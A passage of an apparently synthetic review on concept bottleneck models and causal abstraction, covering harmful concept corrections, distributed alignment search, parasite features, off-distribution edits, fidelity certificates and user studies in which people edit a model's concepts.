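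The bird experiment used 80 sets of 50 concepts drawn from a list of 312, with three hybrid models trained on each set. The models used image features from CLIP, a pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed, and had 32 unlabelled units alongside the concepts. Without either additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average cross-entropy by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them lowered it by 0.0019.

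With the endpoint loss alone, 91.2% of the sampled orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections hardly changed, at 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with the endpoint loss and 78.1% with both. The concept predictions got slightly worse, with mean squared error rising from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.156 with the endpoint loss and 0.146 with both.

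An order of corrections counts as harmful if the average cross-entropy on the test images ever rises more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. With the endpoint loss, the largest rise is typically 0.0054, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the right species by about 0.5% of its value. Correcting all 50 concepts lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.0019, which raises that probability by about 0.2%. The benefit may be so small because the image features and unlabelled units had already supplied most of what the concepts could add.

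### Less harm with less help

Harm can also fall because a model responds less to every correction. If corrections had no effect on a model's predictions, they would never do harm, but they would never help either. The monotonicity loss may encourage weaker responses, because it penalises a rise in loss on each example separately, and the easiest way to avoid such rises is to respond less. It penalises even the rises that an ideal reasoner can't avoid, as with the black-winged bird that isn't a crow.

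Lai and colleagues tested this explanation in November 2026. They held a bird model's uncorrected predictions constant and trained only its response to corrections, with and without the monotonicity penalty. They then rescaled the effect of each concept's correction in both models until their average harm was equal on the data used for fitting. On new images, the two models' average harm, benefit and final loss after single corrections matched to within 0.0005 nats. The models still responded differently in some cases, but for these averages, rescaling the corrections worked as well as training with the penalty.

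Lai and colleagues found a clearer drawback in breast ultrasound. The concepts are six descriptors of a lesion, such as its margin and orientation, and the model predicts whether the lesion is malignant. Two readers labelled the images independently, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. Lai and colleagues trained one CEM to minimise the average loss over the possible states of correction for each image, and another to minimise the loss in the worst state. To compare only the responses to corrections, they gave both models the same uncorrected predictions and tested every way of correcting one to five of the six descriptors.

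Training on the worst state reduced the harm, but it reduced the benefit by more in all 21 combinations of training and test data. When both models had trained on images from one hospital, the model trained on the worst state had a higher final loss than the other, by 0.009 nats on other images from that hospital and by 0.140 nats on a public dataset. On all three image sources, the model with less harm also benefited less from corrections.

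## Causal conditions for an edit to mean what the user intends

An edit can give the output a user wanted without changing the concept the user had in mind. Bidusa and Markovitch's "Economy" edit, for example, may have worked only by pushing reviews towards "positive". To find out, someone has to state what the edit should do to every input, including those it should not affect, and then check whether it does. The theory of causal models provides a way to state the intended effects.

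### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and one equation for each, which computes it from other variables. A neural network already has this form. Its input comes from outside, and an equation computes each activation from earlier values. An intervention replaces some of the equations and keeps the rest.

In these terms, a hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant, and a soft one replaces it with another formula. If a unit computes H = 3x₁ + 2x₂, overwriting H with 5 is hard, and changing the formula to H = 3x₁ is soft. Entering "spur present" in a concept bottleneck model is a hard intervention. Adding a steering vector is soft because the result still varies with the input.

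We can express the user's intention as a second, much smaller causal model, with variables such as "spur", "narrowing" and "grade". Setting "spur" to "present" in the small model has an unambiguous result. The edit to the network means what the user intends if it leads to the same result.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state this condition exactly. Let L be the network, H the small model, and τ a map from the network's states to the values of H's variables. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every input x and every edit that sets some variables I to values i,

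τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

On the left, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the edit first, then run the small model. Both procedures must always give the same answer.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the small model and the network can agree under corresponding edits without this showing where the network represents each of the small model's variables. A constructive abstraction therefore also includes an alignment, which assigns each variable its own block of the network.

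Researchers can't test every possible edit to a real network, so they mostly use interchange interventions, which copy some of the network's activations on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). They then make the matching change in the small model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the small model give the same output.

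### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The small model copies its two inputs into V₁ and V₂ and outputs "true" if both are true. The network uses 1 for true and 0 for false:

- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- score = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

It outputs "true" if the score is above zero. The scores for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are −1.80, −1.20, −0.52 and 0.08, so all four outputs are correct.

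Suppose a researcher thinks that H₁ holds the first input and H₂ the second. They take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy H₁ from the source run into the base run. In the small model, V₁ becomes true while V₂ stays true, so the output should be "true". In the network, H₁ is now 0.60 and H₂ is still 0.94. The score is −0.26, so the network outputs "false".

These are the scores for all 16 pairs:

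| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.80 | −2.14 | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| (0, 1) | −0.86 | −1.20 | 0.08 | −0.26 (should be positive) |
| (1, 0) | −1.46 | −1.80 | −0.52 | −0.86 |
| (1, 1) | −0.52 | −0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The accuracy is 15/16, or 94%, but a network that always answered "false" would still match the small model in 12 of the 16 cases.

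The network does hold the first input, but in a direction that runs across both units. Its weights rotate the input by 20°, so we can rotate the hidden values back:

- Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂
- Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

Now Y₁ equals x₁ and Y₂ equals x₂. For the pair that failed, copying Y₁ gives Y = (1, 1). Rotating this back gives H = (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08, which counts as "true". All 16 pairs now match.

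Even then, the test covers only values of Y₁ that some input produces. If a user enters 0.9 by hand while Y₂ is 1, the score is −0.05 and the answer is "false", although 0.9 looks a lot like "true".

### Searching for the directions to edit

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates each variable of the small model gets.
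2. Start from some rotation matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both sets of activations by R.
4. Copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back and finish the base run.
5. Compare the output with the small model's output for the same swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other pairs.

Only R changes, and the network's weights stay fixed.

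They tested this on a small network that receives four objects and reports whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, equal or unequal. One candidate model computes the two equalities first and then compares them. In the first layer, DAS reached 100% interchange accuracy for this model, while the best assignment of variables to whole neurons reached 73%. These are the best of three runs, measured on training data. For another candidate, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance.

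A perfect score can still mislead a user about what an edit changes. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that seemed to hold the relation between the two words (whether one implies the other), with 100% accuracy. But a second search inside those directions split them almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. A user who swapped the values along these directions to change the relation would therefore be swapping the two words. In the equality network, the same kind of search did no better than chance, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

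### Predicting what the model will do

The small model can also stand for how a particular user reasons. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model m interpretable to a user h if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here τ translates the model's features and outputs into the user's terms. Running the model and translating its output must give the same answer as translating the features and having the user reason from them. This condition is called inference equivariance. In one example, a model receives features that a person would call "one" and "red", and outputs whether a digit is even. For a digit that is neither a one nor red, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". If the digits are all zeros and ones, a person told "not a one, not red" also concludes "even".

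Unlike causal abstraction, this condition doesn't involve edits. The AND network satisfies it for anyone who understands AND, yet copying H₁ gives a result that this person wouldn't predict. The condition is more useful for a concept bottleneck model if we apply it to the label predictor alone. An edited list of concepts is just another input to the label predictor, so a user who can predict its answer for every combination of concepts can also predict the result of every edit. Predicting its answers only for combinations that real inputs produce isn't enough, because correcting one concept can create a combination that no real input produces.

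Translation can fail too. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin concept names in which the value called "unum" (one) is active for zeros and "nulla" is active for ones. With the right dictionary, every prediction matches, but a user who trusts the names and sets "unum" to 1 will get the answer for a zero.

Barbiero and colleagues also name the two kinds of concept edit that Koh and colleagues made. A ground-truth intervention corrects a concept, and a do-intervention sets it to a constant to estimate its average effect on the answer. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats both as special cases of Bayesian updating, with the model's prediction as the prior and the user's entry as the evidence. Both cases treat the entry as certain, but the general form allows for errors in the entry. For example,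 if the model gives a spur a probability of 20% and a doctor who is right 80% of the time enters "present", the updated probability is 50%.

Checking the condition exhaustively is infeasible for all but tiny inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a billion checks per second would take some 40 trillion years. (Both papers say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate for that is around 10⁸⁰, which an image would pass at 17 × 17 pixels.)

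Barbiero and colleagues propose checking the label predictor over combinations of concepts instead of pixels. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but the 112 bird attributes have 5 × 10³³, more than the tiny image, so the label predictor must also consist of simple steps that each use few concepts. Ten steps with three yes-or-no inputs each need only 80 checks.

The 2026 paper treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient. It adds three conditions: the model keeps only the information the task needs, its concepts mean the same as the user's, and it uses the kind of rules the user can follow. For example, someone who reasons only by adding up weighted evidence could not follow a rule that requires exactly one of two statements to be true.

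### Maps that fit any algorithm

The strength of a causal abstraction depends on how freely researchers may choose the map. DAS uses rotations, but the definition allows any reversible map, however complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this makes the definition trivial, because any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs.

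The proof needs four more assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify which input produced a given state, and the third lets it turn an edited state into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then computes the answer, and the network only reads it out.

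Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that such maps are also easy to find. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, they matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

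The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, roughly as the model learned the task, so the restricted test distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks have them.

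Sutter and colleagues reply that restricting the search to linear maps assumes networks store information linearly. A linear search will miss a concept stored in any other way, and there is no principled point at which to stop adding flexibility. An easy safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues did this, distributed alignment search (DAS) stayed at chance on small random networks but rose above it once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

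Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network with one direction that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject and never affects the verb, and another that determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the first activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", the second is −1 for one person and 1 for several, and the network answers "are" if the second is above zero. Then "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), so the network answers "is" in both cases.

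A search can settle on the direction halfway between the two, (1, 1). Copying the component along it from the woman's run to the man's adds (2, 2), which changes the man's activations to (0, 1) and the verb to "are". Gender now seems to control the number of the verb, although the network never uses gender for that. In this toy case, the network's ordinary answers contradict the false account, since it answers "is" for one woman. Someone who tested only copying from women's sentences into men's would miss the contradiction.

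Sutter and colleagues used DAS to find such features in real models, in verb agreement and two-digit addition. The linear maps they used were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

### States the network never visits

An edit may also work by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost never exactly matches one that an input produces, but the mismatch matters here only if it affects the conclusion.

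Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that edited states can easily leave the natural range. Suppose a class's activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both belong to this region, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. They also tested mean-difference edits, sparse autoencoders and DAS, and found that all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

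Some of this is harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing downstream. Other edits activate hidden pathways, meaning parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build an example with four activations that feed three units. The network answers "A" if the units' sum is above zero and "B" otherwise. The edit adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn B into A:

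| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

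Both edits succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which is never active for a natural input, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A. The second works through unit 1, as some natural A inputs do. The side effects may also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, one context value changes the edited answer to a third class, C, although no unedited state gives C at that value.

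Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by adding a penalty to DAS. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activations and the average of natural activations that have the variable values the edit was meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. But they had no way to distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

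Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for whether an edit succeeds through an unintended pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off after an edit shows whether the edit depended on them. An edit's distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. On a task about "he" and "she", edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded properly.

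Liu and Chen use a better check, further downstream. They rerun the edited network while holding each later unit within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, this check identified edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better on most of those models, but not reliably.

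Optimised edits seem the most likely to succeed through unintended pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were detectable, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a verb-agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the real signal. These figures can't include pathways that keep every unit in range.

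### What each kind of evidence supports

Several of these problems come from drawing a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has a rung each for association, intervention and counterfactuals:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A description predicts when a feature is active | The description separates texts that activate the feature from others | The feature affects the output |
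| Removing a circuit changes behaviour on the test prompts | Removal has this effect on those prompts | The behaviour is located only there |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a certain edit would have caused a refusal | The edit would have worked in that run | It works on other prompts |

They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a specific edit to specific activations in a deterministic network, because anyone with access can rerun the prompt with the edit and check the result. It does apply to claims about concepts, because to know what the model would have answered if it had considered the request harmful, we first need to know that the edit changed that judgment and nothing else.

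Whether an edit means what the user intends is a question of identifiability, which asks if the evidence rules out other explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns features from those changes can't separate them, and a user who edits "sentiment" will also edit the topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, two explanations of a network can agree on every test so far but predict different results for a new kind of edit.

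### Guarantees about a success rate

Interchange accuracy is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds statistical guarantees, which require the tester to declare three things in advance:

- **What they sample:** an input and an edit, each drawn at random from a stated distribution. For interchange interventions, the edit consists of a second input and a random choice of which coordinates to copy from it.
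- **What they bound:** a score between 0 and 1 for each trial, such as 1 if the network and its simplified version disagree and 0 if they agree. Fidelity is 1 minus the average score.
- **Which edits the claim covers:** those in the stated distribution, such as copying each coordinate with probability p.

With n trials fixed in advance, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 trials and 95% confidence, that is ±0.019. But people tend to look at the results as they come in and stop when they like them, which invalidates this bound. A version that holds at every stopping point gives ±0.046. A third method also accounts for how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials.

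Testers may also oversample edits they expect to fail. To estimate the average score under the original distribution, they multiply each score by the edit's original probability divided by the probability with which they drew it.

In one experiment, the network classifies handwritten digits, and each simplified version keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer:

| How the network was simplified | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 |
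|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

When each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, 64 trials were enough to certify that the best version's fidelity was at least 0.90. When the chance was 50%, no version came close. A claim that a simplification is faithful therefore has a definite meaning only if it specifies the edits.

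A certificate shows how precisely the tester knows the average, but it doesn't show whether the small model describes the network's real mechanism, so a parasite feature could pass with a very narrow margin of error. A high average also doesn't guarantee success for a user whose edits differ from the tester's. In the AND network, copying H₁ works for 15 of the 16 pairs, so a tester who draws pairs evenly could, with enough trials, certify a fidelity of at least 90%. But suppose a user only wants to switch the first input on when the second is already on. This user starts from (0, 1) and can copy H₁ from either (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the edit fails with one of those two sources.

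## What happens when people do the intervening

In most of the experiments described so far, software replaced a model's predictions with stored labels. People, unlike software, overlook wrong concepts, misjudge blurry images and enter false values out of curiosity. They also have to decide when to stop.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues let people edit the concepts of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with sliders from 0 to 1. The 12 participants in their first study were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of these images correctly.

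In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack. The model read the cards from a picture, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Everyone played one game alone and 14 with the model's advice. Half of the players had an accurate model and half had an inaccurate one. In testing, the accurate model's recommendations had matched a standard strategy guide 98.9% of the time, and the inaccurate model's had matched it 81.3% of the time.

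Each half consisted of four groups of 13 players, who saw different amounts of the model's working. Some of them also saw heat maps of the parts of the picture that the model had used. These are the players' own scores:

| What players could see or do | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| See the recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| See the concepts too | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Edit the concepts, and did | 83.8% | 84.3% |
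| Edit the concepts, but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Edit with heat maps, and did | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Edit with heat maps, but didn't | 83.4% | 83.5% |

In the game without advice, players scored 74.4%. Seeing the concepts made them significantly more accurate than seeing only the recommendation (p = 0.042). Editing the concepts didn't significantly improve on that. With the inaccurate model, players who edited did better than those who could have edited but didn't. However, players chose whether to edit, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Doctors who edited scored 78.6%, and those who didn't scored 78.0%.

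Furby and colleagues also measured how the edits changed the *model's* accuracy. Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 edits on 32 images. The model was about as accurate as before after one to three edits, but less accurate after more. In the Blackjack study, 23 of the 52 players who could edit made 243 edits. The accurate model got slightly worse at first and then much worse, while the inaccurate model improved or stayed the same.

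People's edits mostly made the concept labels more accurate. In the expert study and with the inaccurate Blackjack model, edits raised or preserved both precision (the share of concepts marked as present that are present) and recall (the share of present concepts that are marked). With the accurate Blackjack model, precision fell below its starting value, and recall dipped before recovering.

### Why better concepts didn't give better answers

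Furby and colleagues think that the model and the participants gave weight to different concepts. A doctor might correct the finding that matters most in a clinic, while the label predictor relies on another. This fits well with their result that only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. But it explains a lack of improvement better than a decline, because correcting a concept that the model doesn't use should leave its answer unchanged.

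Some of the decline probably comes from people exploring. Furby and colleagues classify an edit as an error correction if the person changes the concept only once for that image and moves it to within 0.1 of 0 or 1. They count everything else as an adjustment, made when someone is unsure or wants to see how the model responds. With the accurate Blackjack model, 73 of 84 edits were adjustments, compared with 87 of 159 for the inaccurate one. The accurate model had predicted 99.8% of its concepts correctly in testing, so almost any edit had to make them worse. A player who enters a different total to see what the model would recommend lowers its measured accuracy without being misled. In 60 of the 243 edits, players also moved the values back close to where they had started.

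Exploration explains the doctors' results less well, because their edits did improve the concepts. The label predictor may have responded badly when doctors corrected only some of an image's concepts, since even true values can make a prediction worse. The sliders could also have contributed, because they let people enter values such as 0.6 for a finding that is either present or absent. In Blackjack, changing a hand's total from 15 to 16 apparently took two edits, lowering one concept and raising another, and after the first the model received a hand with two totals or none.

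The sample is also tiny, with only 32 edited images, so the standard error of a percentage is about 8 points, and the results after four or more edits depend on only a few of them. Furby and colleagues could have distinguished between some of these explanations by plotting the model's accuracy separately after true and false entries, but their curves combine the two.

Their evidence about trust has a similar problem. They measure trust by how often doctors agreed with the model's initial diagnosis, which was 81.8% of the time on images the doctors didn't edit and 65.6% on images they did. Since the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that editing kept doctors from trusting it too much. But the doctors may have edited when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

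The paper also reports a higher figure for the edited images, 78.1%, which counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave during the process. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, every image on which the model changed its answer counts as agreement, whichever diagnosis the doctor chose. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as at the start.

### Emails and sparrows

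Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise the earlier study for its small groups, its sliders and its lack of a group that worked without the model. In one of their own two studies, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 classified photos as one of two species of sparrow. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. It used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, which people could switch on or off with a click.

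| Participants' accuracy | No model | Model's answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Even the best groups scored only slightly above the 80% that someone would have scored by copying the model every time. All three kinds of support beat having no model for emails, but only the two that included concepts did so for sparrows. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from each other overall in either study, although seeing the concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes about emails. When the model's answer was wrong, people who could see but not edit the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

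People mostly edited concepts the model had got wrong, but they left many other errors uncorrected. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of the people who could edit never did. Some edits may have been experiments, because the instructions invited people to see whether the model's answer would change.

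The best evidence that editing helps comes from the sparrow photos. People were right on 88% of the photos for which they edited something and on 79% of the others. Excluding people who never edited raises the group's average to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who edited may have been more motivated, but doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. The email result only slightly weakens the motivation explanation, because motivation could easily matter more in a task where looking carefully improves accuracy, and the comparison group still includes its less motivated members.

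The sparrow study also excluded 196 people for failing an attention check, and 130 of them were in the group without a model. If the checks removed the less careful people, those who remained in that group may have scored higher than usual, and the study would then understate how much the model helped. After the first 400 participants, Bogani and colleagues assigned people to whichever groups were short of participants, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

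Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, each additional wrong concept seemed to make people less likely to accept a correct classification when they could only look at the concepts, but not when they could edit them. The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was significant by itself.

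### Entering "probably present"

A correction assumes that the concept has a true value that the user can recognise. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in their own study using the same written definitions, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails. An interface with only "on" and "off" forces people to choose even where labellers disagree.

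Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when people enter a probability instead of a definite yes or no. Many concept models can accept a probability without a change to their design. If a person is 70% sure that a concept is present, a CBM whose label predictor takes probabilities receives 0.7 instead of 1, and one whose predictor takes logits would receive ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A concept embedding model (CEM) mixes 70% of the concept's "present" vector with 30% of its "absent" vector.

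The people who labelled the standard bird dataset marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and nobody knows what probabilities they had in mind. "Probably" may not mean 0.7, for example. Collins and colleagues tried several values for it, and the choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly.

They also had to decide which options the doubt applied to. Suppose a beak has one of five shapes, and someone answers "probably dagger-shaped", which counts as 70% certain. If the person hesitated only between dagger-shaped and pointed, the entries should be 0.7, 0.3 and three zeros. If the software instead treats the yes or no for each shape as 70% certain, it enters 0.7 for dagger-shaped and 0.3 for each of the other four, which add up to 1.9 instead of 1. Spreading the doubt over all the options this way made corrections considerably less useful.

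Even an accurate probability can produce the wrong answer if the label predictor was trained only on zeros and ones. Suppose a model computes the probability of severe arthritis as σ(10 × narrowing − 5). If a person enters 0.7 because there is a 70% chance of narrowing, the model outputs σ(2), or 88%. The correct answer is the average of the two possible cases, weighted by their probabilities: 0.7 × 99.3% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 70%. The software could run the label predictor for both cases and average the results, but ten uncertain concepts would require 1,024 runs.

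Collins and colleagues tried training models on uncertain labels. Models trained only on labels with no uncertainty benefited much less from corrections when the simulated user was unsure. Training with some uncertainty restored part of the benefit, but too much did harm.

The real answers came from 89 people recruited online. Each person described two bird photos using all 28 groups of concepts, which gave 4,984 answers. They selected the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. Most were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple. On average, they rated unlikely options too low and likely ones too high, and they often rounded to 0 or 100.

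These answers were difficult for the models to use. Even when an idealised rule chose the most helpful concept to ask about next, some answers turned a correct classification into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels reduced the problem without removing it. (About half of the photos were ones that the models usually got wrong, so this was a hard test.)

Entering 0.7 also discards the model's estimate. If the evidence supports the model's estimate of 0.95, a hesitant user makes the value worse. The Bayesian update that Barbiero and colleagues describe would combine the user's value with the model's, but it requires an estimate of the user's reliability, which varied widely in this study.

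### Engineers with a steering slider

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they corrected an image model, CLIP. Seven had never steered a model before. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into components, and a web tool ranked the components by how much they contributed to the prediction. Participants could then move a slider m between −1 and 1, which changed a component's activation from a to a(1 + m), so that −1 turned the component off and 1 doubled its strength.

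The researchers chose two faults in advance. In the first, text in the picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a photo shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job, such as from doctor to nurse. Participants first looked for the cause without the slider and then used it to correct the prediction.

All eight participants corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. One person corrected the first without working out what was wrong. Seven suppressed components they suspected, and two strengthened components for the right answer; one did both. The tool may have encouraged suppression, since its list began with the components that had contributed most to the wrong prediction.

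This was an easy test, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The faults were visible in the pictures, and the tool displayed the true label beside each picture. Someone who knows that a photo shows a banana can strengthen banana components until the model classifies it as one, whatever caused the mistake. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether people can find an unknown fault.

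Three of the eight participants worried that changing one component could affect others, and three pointed out that correcting a single image doesn't show that the same edit works elsewhere. One suggested that the tool display a score for each edit's effect on the model as a whole. Only one participant understood what the slider did to the activation. Several others thought it adjusted the model's weights, which would have affected every later image too.

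### Feedback in words, and edits to match a preference

People can also give feedback in ordinary language, which software then turns into an edit. Majumder, He and McAuley (2022) tested this in *INTERFAIR* with ten people and 500 short biographies. A model with fixed weights predicted the profession of each biography's subject and gave every word two scores between 0 and 1, one for its importance to the profession and one for how much it revealed about gender.

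A user might write "Angela Lindvall is a woman's name". A language model translates this into "high" (1) for the words of the name, and the software replaces their gender scores with

α × old score + (1 − α) × user's score

With α = 0.5, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.6. The software then adjusts the model's activations to fit the new scores and recomputes the prediction. A simpler version leaves the activations unchanged and reduces the importance of words with a high gender score.

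To measure bias, Majumder and colleagues tested how well a separate program could detect gender from the words the model relied on. The program's score fell from 0.38 to 0.33 with the simpler version and to 0.30 with the activation edit. The paper reports the absolute drop, as a "5 to 8%" reduction, but relative to the starting score the reduction is 13% to 21%. Accuracy stayed at 80.1%, but only because users were instructed to keep the prediction the same.

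When users could also change predictions that looked wrong, accuracy rose to 85.2% with the activation edit, and the bias score was 0.33. Some of this gain may come from the users' own reading of the biographies. Majumder and colleagues didn't measure how often the same people would have named the right profession without the model.

A small pilot study suggests that the form of the feedback matters. Buttons that set each word to "high" or "low" confused five people with no background in the field, who found writing sentences more natural. Five others who had taken a relevant course had no trouble with the buttons.

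Users' corrections are more reliable when they concern their own taste, on which they are the authority. Furby and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which editing the concepts in their own profiles made users' recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. In another study they cite, people could choose which part of a photo a classifier should focus on, but they labelled 72.7% of the images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions.

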